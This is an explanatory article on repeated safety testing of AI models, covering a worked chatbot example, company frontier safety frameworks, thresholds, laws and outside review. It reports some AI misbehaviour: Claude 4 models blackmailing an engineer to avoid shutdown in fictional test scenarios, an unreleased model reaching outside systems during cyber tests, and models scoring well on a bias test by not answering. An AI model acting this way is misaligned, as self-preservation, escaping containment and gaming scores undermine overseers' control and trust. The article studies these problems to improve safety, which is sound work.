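# Repeated safety evaluation of AI systems and its role in development and release

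## What an evaluation cycle is

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) test their models for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour, change the model or its safeguards, and test again. Safeguards are protections within or around a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, or monitoring for misuse. Each test, called an evaluation, measures what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation round is one pass of testing on one version of a model, and it ends in a decision or a change. Rounds make up an evaluation cycle when the results of one round shape the model, its safeguards or the tests in the next. The cycle begins before the public can use a model and continues afterwards.

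### Building a language model

Most of these systems are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers train such a model by adjusting a vast number of internal values until its output fits a body of examples, rather than by writing rules for its answers. Nobody can tell from those values how the model will reply to, for example, a parent asking about a dose of paracetamol, so testers have to ask it many times and in many ways.

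Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by an international group of experts. The resulting base model contains a great deal of information but has no consistent way of responding to people, and may answer a question with more questions.

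In post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, then collects people's judgements of its answers and uses them to train it towards the kind they prefer. Much of a chatbot's readiness to refuse dangerous requests comes from this stage. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification. Finally, they build the model into a product with a chat window, filters and perhaps web access. A test of the model alone can therefore miss both what the filters would catch and what web access makes possible.

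A developer can test a model at five stages. During training, it can test any checkpoint, a saved snapshot of the unfinished model. It can then test a candidate model, a version it is considering for release. The remaining stages are internal use by the company's own staff, limited release to a small group of outsiders, and general release. The protections also change across these stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sealed-off computing environments during research, close monitoring during internal use, and defences against large-scale misuse once outsiders have access.

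In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why testing should not all wait until a model is finished. They cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which people understand a technology's effects best once it is in wide use, but by then have lost much of their power to shape it. A test on a checkpoint comes early enough to change the training, but it can only hint at harm in the world. Measurement after release captures real harm, but only once it has begun. Testing at several points helps developers manage this trade-off but does not remove it.

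### Kinds of evaluation

A capability test checks whether a model can do something at all, such as find a flaw in software or explain a laboratory procedure. Many are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions marked in a standard way, which let developers compare models or versions.

A test of behaviour measures what the model does when a user makes a request. The usual result is a misbehaviour rate, which is the share of conversations or tasks in which the model shows a defined unwanted behaviour. A model that could explain how to poison someone may still refuse to, so a low misbehaviour rate is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

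In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail. Unlike a fixed benchmark, red-teamers can adapt to the model they are testing. Their results are less consistent, however, because they depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack it makes and what tools the model has. Red-teamers also do much of the work of testing whether safeguards such as filters, refusals and monitors withstand attack.

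Some evaluations measure how much a model helps the people using it. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes "uplift studies", in which testers attempt a task with and without the model. Differences between testers can make the results noisy. CSET cites a study of planning for biological attacks in which participants' own expertise was more likely to affect their success than access to a language model was.

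Testers measure that danger through proxies, such as the accuracy of a protocol or the hours a planner saves, rather than by staging an attack. This reliance on proxies is a large part of the case for measurement in real use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes such measurement as comparing what happens after release with the earlier risk analysis. It names three sources of data: how businesses integrate and use the model, how people use the applications built on it, and reports of impacts and incidents.

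### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests a candidate model for a general-purpose chatbot in 1,000 scripted conversations in which a user wants medical advice. Doctors mark the answers against a written definition of harmful advice and find harm in 40, a misbehaviour rate of 4 per cent. The developer had decided beforehand not to release any model with a rate above 1 per cent to outsiders (real thresholds are seldom so simple). It therefore withholds the model and trains it further.

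The doctors then read the 40 failures closely. In 22 the model overlooked a dangerous combination of medicines, in 11 it recommended an adult's dose for a child, and the other 7 have nothing obvious in common. The developer writes training examples about combinations and doses, then retrains the model.

The second version gives harmful advice in only 4 of the old 1,000 conversations, a tenth as many as the first version. This result may overstate the improvement, because the developer built the new training examples around failures in these same conversations. The developer therefore also runs both versions on a held-out test, which is a test not used for training or for choosing between versions. It consists of 1,000 new conversations by writers who have not seen the training examples. The first version fails 38 times, about as often as on the old set, so the new conversations are about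 as hard as the old ones. The second version fails 14 times, which is still an improvement, but by a factor of about 2.7 instead of 10.

This round also includes a test of 500 harmless health questions, such as how long a cold lasts. It is a regression test, which is repeated after a change to see whether something that used to work has broken. The first version answered 490 of the questions. The second answers 410, and for the remaining 90 it only recommends seeing a doctor.

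A model can lower its rate of harmful answers by answering less, and a developer who watches a single score may not notice. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives an example in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023). Some of its models had scored exactly zero, the ideal result, on a test of social bias. A colleague who had helped design the test wondered whether the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out that they were not.

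The developer rejects the second version, which fails on both counts. For the third version, the developer trains on pairs of questions that look alike, one dangerous and one harmless, and brings in another fresh set of 1,000 conversations.

| Version (invented figures) | Harmful answers, old 1,000 | Harmful answers, fresh 1,000 | Harmless questions answered, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 38 | 490 |
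| Second | 4 | 14 | 410 |
| Third | 5 | 9 | 480 |

The third version passes, with nine failures against a limit of ten. The margin is thin, and another thousand conversations might have changed the result. The third decision is a limited release to 5,000 users, with monitoring.

Over four weeks, these users hold 20,000 conversations about their health. With the users' consent, doctors read a random sample of 2,000. Results from the last test implied about 18 harmful answers in a sample of that size, but the doctors find 30. In 19 of the 30, the user had mentioned a medicine early in a long conversation, and the model's later advice did not take it into account. Re-running the scripted conversations could not have exposed this problem, because they were all short.

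The fourth decision is to keep access at 5,000 users, turn the 19 failures into new tests, and retrain. OpenAI did something similar with a long-running model in 2026 (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). The fourth version passes the old and new tests, and a second sample of 2,000 real conversations contains 12 harmful answers, or 0.6 per cent. The fifth decision is general release with continued sampling. If the doctors had found something serious, the developer could have chosen a rollback, which means withdrawing the new version and restoring an earlier one.

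Every round in this story ended with somebody choosing between a few concrete actions. El Filali and Bedar (2026) centre their account on these choices in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*. They see evaluation as the link between an organisation's stated limits and its decisions on approval, wider use or rollback, so they want outsiders to be able to audit the tests and the marking.

### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

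The practice of releasing a language model in steps, and studying each step before the next, goes back to at least 2019. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. It built the model in four sizes and at first published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. A version with 355 million parameters followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

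OpenAI used the intervals to gather evidence. Under agreements with the company, four research institutions studied how readily people believed the model's text, how extremists might use the model, what biases it had and how well software could detect its output. OpenAI's own staff monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found discussion of misuse, mostly among people with little technical skill, but no sign that anyone was carrying it out. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that a state or a well-organised criminal group would not plan its work on a public forum. The delay also became less useful over time, since outside students had replicated the model.

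OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, each a model of a different size that anyone could download. With GPT-3, in 2020, it kept the model on its own computers and gave outside developers access through an online interface, beginning with a private trial. This let the company watch how people used the model and cut off abusers. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the misuse OpenAI found often differed from what it had prepared for. The company had worried about political disinformation, so it had limited the length of the model's output. It later stopped hundreds of actors with a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products, and a pilot study showed that the length limits had little effect on violations of its rules. This is probably the best early evidence for learning from release, because more laboratory testing seems unlikely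 to have corrected the company's guess about what people would want to do.

By 2023 OpenAI had made this a general strategy, which it calls iterative deployment. It releases successive models and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer, whereas a staged release widens access to a single model as evidence comes in. *Planning for AGI and beyond* concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is generally smarter than people. In it, OpenAI proposed to release less powerful systems first and learn from them, to avoid "one shot to get it right" scenarios, and said it would change the plan if the risks of release came to outweigh the benefits. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) gives the shorter argument that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab".

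OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later presented iterative deployment as a principle that suits gradual progress, and the company's caution over GPT-2 as the product of an older belief that AGI would arrive in one jump. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported that Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected to this account. Brundage said that the release was already iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step, and that none of the caution rested on a belief in sudden jumps. The 2019 account, which Brundage co-wrote, supports this, since the stated purpose of the stages was to let findings from smaller models guide decisions about larger ones.

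Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. If people come to remember early caution as a mistake, a developer may feel free to keep releasing models until someone produces overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small, but that a new model may differ greatly from the last.

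### Improvement and safety

Both objections depend on the difference between claiming that repeated testing improves a system and claiming that it shows the system is safe.

The first claim needs only a fair comparison between versions, which the invented developer has. Its model went from 38 harmful answers in a thousand to 9 on fresh test conversations, and from 15 in a thousand to 6 among real users. The second claim must be true of the system as it stands, in all the conditions people will use it in, including those nobody thought to test. Suppose the chatbot handles a million health conversations a month after general release. At 6 harmful answers in a thousand, that makes 6,000 a month. Whether this is acceptable depends on how bad the harm is and what the users would have done without a chatbot, and repeating the same tests would not settle either question.

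At Google DeepMind, Weidinger and colleagues divide their evaluations similarly. Development evaluations regularly show the people building a model how its checkpoints are performing. Assurance evaluations come before a release decision, cover the most critical areas, and use prompts that the development team cannot see. A test can move from one role to the other. In the medical example, the old 1,000 conversations lost most of their value for assurance once the developer had trained on the failures found in them.

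Even a clean result on unseen prompts is limited evidence of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, since flaws often escape testers, especially those with little access or few resources. Other industries go beyond test results and use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability adds new complexity.

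## When models are tested again, and what the results decide

The developer in the medical example began a new round of tests each time it retrained its chatbot. Large AI companies change their models more often than they can test them thoroughly, so they need rules for when to start a round and how to act on the results. They publish many of these rules in documents called frontier safety frameworks. The frameworks cover the most serious risks, such as help with making biological weapons or carrying out large cyberattacks, while other policies cover everyday failures like bad medical advice.

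### What starts a new round

A round can start because the model has grown, because enough time has passed, or because something has happened.

The early frameworks measured growth mainly by "effective" training compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train a model, adjusted for better methods. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a developer that uses three times as much computing with algorithms three times as efficient increases its effective compute ninefold. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's first policy, three months earlier, set the threshold at a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed for sixfold. The wide range suggests that nobody had much evidence about how far a dangerous ability could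 advance between tests.

One advantage of a compute rule is that it applies during training, before anyone can use the model. But models also gain abilities without a much larger training run. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributes the company's more frequent releases to advances in reasoning that bring new abilities with less training than before.

Testing on a fixed schedule covers improvements that build up in small steps, such as better post-training. Anthropic's first policy required testing at least every three months, and Google DeepMind aimed to test after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Outsiders can easily check whether a company has kept to its schedule, but the interval doesn't adjust to how quickly models are improving.

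Some events can be a reason to test again even when the model has barely changed and little time has passed. A model that gains a web browser can do things it could not do before, a wider release brings users with new purposes, and an incident may reveal something that earlier tests missed. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, OpenAI records its reasons for accepting a model's risks, along with foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. For example, the reason might be that a model loses track of its task after an hour and so could not carry out a long cyberattack. A new tool that kept the model on task for days would remove that reason, and the company would know that it had to test again.

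The companies now rely less on fixed steps than they did. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must analyse any model it publicly releases that is "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of pursuing goals its developers did not intend or of automating research, it must analyse that model within 30 days.

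OpenAI measures dangerous abilities for each release its framework covers. It uses quick evaluations that can keep up with frequent releases, and periodic deeper studies to check that the quick ones work. In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" for its early-warning tests, low enough to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or adjust the threshold. The time between tests should depend on the pace of progress in this way, although the company still chooses both.

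### How Anthropic gave up fixed intervals

Anthropic's published accounts of its own difficulties show how fixed intervals worked in practice. Its first policy combined them with a safety buffer. Testers had to set each test to flag a model while its effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that only just passed could grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level.

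In October 2024 the company reviewed how well it had followed these rules (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, having used the time to improve elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. Some tests still lacked basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best. In one area, the testers had not designed their evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer, and they had no technique that could predict that far ahead with confidence.

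The new policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, kept the fourfold step and dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic explained that the three-month deadline had pushed teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. This concern is reasonable, since a hurried test can miss an ability that a patient user would find. But the change also relaxed a deadline that Anthropic had missed by three days.

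By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automating AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold, but acknowledged that this required more subjective assessments than it would like. To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

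Later that month Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, a complete rewrite that introduced Risk Reports. These cover every publicly released model and some that only staff can use, including any that carry out large-scale research without human direction. A report has to describe the models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards in place, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. This goes beyond a list of test scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August contains eight numbered claims about misaligned models alone.

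The rewrite also loosened the connection between a result and what the company must do about it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

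Critics disagreed about how bad this was. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) was milder in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, preferring honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep in practice. GovAI welcomed the extra transparency but pointed out that the reports still rely largely on Anthropic's account of itself. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

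Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Two of the revisions, in April and July, changed the definition of the threshold for automated research. Some of this revision was probably unavoidable, because the company had found the threshold hard to put into measurable terms. But the changes make successive rounds harder to compare, since a model that fell below the threshold in March and another that did so in August were judged by slightly different definitions.

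### How far models can move between rounds

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At this pace, a developer that tests every six months lets about 7 points of progress go untested between rounds. If the pace doubled, the developer would have to test every three months to keep the gap at 7 points.

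Anthropic may already have come close to doubling the pace at which it improves its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying measurement, a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

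| Pace, compared with 14 points a year | Points gained in six months | Interval that keeps the gap at 7 points |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.0 | 6.0 months |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 9.8 | 4.3 months |
| 1.5 times (low end of the interval) | 10.5 | 4.0 months |
| 1.9 times (main estimate) | 13.3 | 3.2 months |
| 2.8 times (high end of the interval) | 19.6 | 2.1 months |

The table is only an illustration. Epoch's trend covers the best models from any company and already includes most of the faster year, while METR compared Anthropic with its own past. METR's figure also depends on how analysts treat the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods and notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. A general index also doesn't measure danger, since a model that gains 7 points might be no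 better at planning a biological attack, while one that gains only 2 could be much better at it.

METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, according to Lorica. A rule based on raw compute would therefore have kept to the old timetable while the models improved twice as fast. Effective compute should do better because it includes gains in efficiency. With the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, a fourfold step takes about seven and a half months. If progress were twice as fast, two years' growth would happen in one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and the same step would take just under four months. In a fixed six-month interval, it would grow ninefold, which is more than the old sixfold buffer. However, the developer has to estimate its efficiency gains to use effective compute, whereas anyone can check whether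 a fixed interval has passed.

Companies also test candidate models before release, so these gaps do not mean that they release models 7 or 14 points beyond anything they have tested. The interval matters more for models that staff already use internally and for improvements made to models after release. It also matters to readers of the published reports. Anthropic's Risk Reports can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so by the time the next one appears, a reader may be relying on a description seven months old, unless one of the rules for individual models has prompted an update. Seven months is about 8 points of progress on Epoch's trend, or 16 at double the pace.

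### From a result to a decision

A threshold links test results to what a developer does next. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of its three main areas of concern: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI will not release a High model without adequate safeguards. A Critical model needs them even during development, and OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

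OpenAI runs quick evaluations as proxies for these abilities and decides beforehand what score would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. A low score can help rule that out. A high score is not proof, so testers look for stronger evidence, for example from expert red-teamers or outside evaluators, before the company makes an overall judgement.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a safety margin by treating a model's performance in a single round of testing as a lower bound, since better tools and prompts may later improve it. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence that it was, because it could not rule this out. The margin shifts the burden of proof towards showing that a model is still below the threshold. It also becomes more burdensome as models approach the threshold and the tests become less conclusive, as Anthropic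 found with Opus 4.6.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, staff experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the report is adequate and what to do about development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help keep it to its public mission. The report needs the approval of the board and the trust only if a major part of its case is that other companies' models create similar risks anyway.

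| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular testing or reporting | A Risk Report every three to six months | Each release the framework covers | Early-warning tests, more often if progress speeds up |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on advice from the Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |
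| What follows a crossed threshold | A published risk analysis, and delay in certain competitive situations | Safeguards before release, or a halt to development at the Critical level | No general release until the governance body accepts a safety case |

All three companies make the final decision internally. This lets executives stop a training run within hours, but the same people answer for revenue and for keeping up with competitors. Outsiders have also found the rules for stopping vague. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The best score was 35 per cent, and the companies generally failed to specify at what level of ability they would pause development.

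OpenAI had at least written down such a level, and in August 2026 it had to act on it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had gained access to systems outside the company during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. It also tightened the isolation of its research systems, restricted their network access and expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and use of tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, they must halt the process that caused it.

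The company estimated that the monitoring would use about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. eWeek reported no date for resuming the paused run.

It is debatable how closely this followed the framework. The rule for a Critical model calls for a halt to further development, but OpenAI announced a pause in one training run, its largest. The company also had not yet worked out the safeguards it would need, which the 2025 text had left for later. The August announcement included plans for another version of the framework, because OpenAI considered the original, mostly from 2023, out of date for models that could hack on their own. The threshold helped by giving the company a reason, already in writing, to stop and add protections, but it would have helped more if the company had specified those protections in advance.

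In November, Anthropic reported meeting a threshold in its own policy, which counts automated research as a danger if the company observes or expects progress at double its earlier rate and AI is plausibly the cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that the company issued a day apart. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic reported that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a securities filing on 10 November, it reported that the company as a whole had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the first assessment concerns a single model and the second concerns where the research is heading.

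A threshold that includes expectations can provide a safety margin by giving warning before a dangerous model exists, but meeting it does not oblige Anthropic to stop. If the threshold is met and the Risk Report is so heavily redacted that readers could not judge its conclusions, the policy requires outside review. Anthropic has committed to delaying its work only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead or strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make a strong case for safety. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

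### Laws that require repetition

Until recently, a company could change or drop any of these rules whenever it liked. Laws now require some repeated evaluations but mostly let developers choose the tests and thresholds.

The European Union's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the most explicit about when to test. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most powerful models must carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the European market. They must also run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, using measures such as time, training compute, stage of development or user access. If the case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds, for example because of a new tool or a serious incident, they must update their report to the EU's AI Office.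 For their most capable models, they must generally update it at least every six months, even without such a change.

The Code also sets deadlines for a developer's first report of a serious incident: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

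California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and review it at least once a year. They must publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. This last duty covers models that may never be released, and so might not be tested if only a release prompted testing. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

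New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, cuts the reporting deadline to 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act applies to frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

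OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and Europe, and those requirements made it cover more than the company's own Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework reserves the term "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, though OpenAI thinks monitoring after release is a better response to that risk than testing beforehand.

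The US government now also has a say in release decisions. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) traces how this happened. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that plans its testing rounds around its own framework may therefore find that the government wants another round, on terms that no published rule sets out.

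### Outside reviewers

All of these arrangements depend on someone being able to check what a company reports about itself. METR made the main attempts to do this in 2026. In February and March it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. According to METR's announcement, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

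Anthropic then brought six METR employees into its offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports the terms, which the company announced on 15 October. The six received company equipment and could use internal tools with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides whether a particular fact belongs in one of them. The company was also in early talks about evaluation work with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

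The assessment of Anthropic's pace, published on 5 November, relied on this kind of access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. Bot Mutiny reported that METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. METR could not freely examine all of Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

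Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and indicate where its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot check the estimate themselves.

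METR seems willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Public criticism like this is better evidence of independence than the terms of a contract, because a captured reviewer would have little reason to publish it.

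Anthropic's policy also restricts who may conduct a formal external review. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in the company, and its success should not depend entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies. The individual reviewers cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there. The company redacts the material it gives reviewers only where the law or the protection of its legal rights requires it. It asks them for public comments within 30 days, which must cover whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve them.

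Even a reviewer who meets all these conditions may produce little that others can use. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection in its title. Irene Solaiman, who led the 2019 report on the release of GPT-2 and is now chief policy officer at Hugging Face, made related points in October. According to EconoTimes' summary, she said that reviewers need expertise that suits the system they are examining, and that their results are hard to compare if each uses a different method. She also said that repeating a test may require the model's weights (its parameters), which companies seldom share, and that the software around a model matters because a weaker model with better software can outperform a stronger one.

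Access is still useful despite these objections. METR could hardly have estimated Anthropic's pace from public data alone, and its estimate is more credible than one from the company would have been. But for outsiders, the value of the work depends on METR's reputation, at least until another group can repeat the analysis.

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. The comparison makes the present arrangement sound stronger than it is, because bank examiners have legal powers and do not need the bank's permission to be there, while METR's staff work at Anthropic by agreement with the company. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them, what access to give them and how to protect their independence.

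## How test failures are turned into changes in the model

Between rounds of testing, the developer's staff sort the failures, look for a cause, choose and apply a remedy, and test again. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this has become a standard process at Anthropic. The team forms a hypothesis about the root cause of a bad behaviour and runs experiments to check it. The team then tries remedies until one works on a held-out test, applies that remedy in a full-scale training run, and monitors the run for both the intended improvement and unexpected effects.

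### What a test must measure to guide a repair

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that somebody built. The company also uses these evaluations to help decide what the next round of safety training should focus on. An evaluation that measures the wrong thing can therefore misdirect the training as well as produce a misleading score.

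Under this guidance, testers judge whether an answer makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. They need requests from people who want something harmful and from people who mean well but ask about something risky, such as the dose of a drug. Refusing is usually right when someone wants to poison a colleague, but it may leave a worried parent guessing at a safe dose. If a test counted every refusal as safe, training on its results would push the model towards refusing the parent too.

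Staff who fix a model also need more detail than a score gives them. The invented medical developer could withhold its chatbot based on the misbehaviour rate, but it needed the doctors' notes on each failure to fix the chatbot.

### Sorting the failures and finding a cause

Most of the chatbot's failures involved either dangerous combinations of medicines or wrong doses for children. The developer need not fix the larger group first, since a single fatal dose matters more than several answers that would upset a stomach. The seven cases that fitted neither group are the hardest to act on. They may be random errors that no training would remove, or early signs of a fault that the test barely covers. The developer would have to write more conversations like them to find out.

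The same bad behaviour can have different causes, which call for different remedies. Kutasov and colleagues started from a set of fictional scenarios in which models from several companies had behaved very badly. In one, a model running a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes tried to blackmail him. The researchers considered three explanations. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded such conduct, other parts of the training might have produced it as a side effect, or the safety training might never have covered such situations, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

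The researchers concluded that a gap in the safety training was largely responsible for the blackmail. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. One experiment changed the name of the AI in a scenario about sabotaging research, and the model misbehaved more often when the AI was not called Claude. This fits the idea that the model was continuing a dramatic story and drawing on how AIs behave in science fiction. In other experiments, better safety data improved the model's behavior, and further reinforcement learning did not undo the improvement. If reinforcement learning had caused the blackmail, more of it should have brought the blackmail back.

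When the team suspects that one part of the training caused a failure, it can run the training with and without that part and compare the results. These experiments are expensive because each one involves training a model, so most used mid-sized and small Claude models.

Catching faults by reading the training data would take less effort. Anthropic has tried this by checking a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards against its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. It no longer does so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The result is somewhat reassuring about the data the company has. But a review that looks for bad examples is poorly suited to finding a gap like the one behind the blackmail, where every example may be fine and a whole kind is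 missing.

### Choosing a remedy

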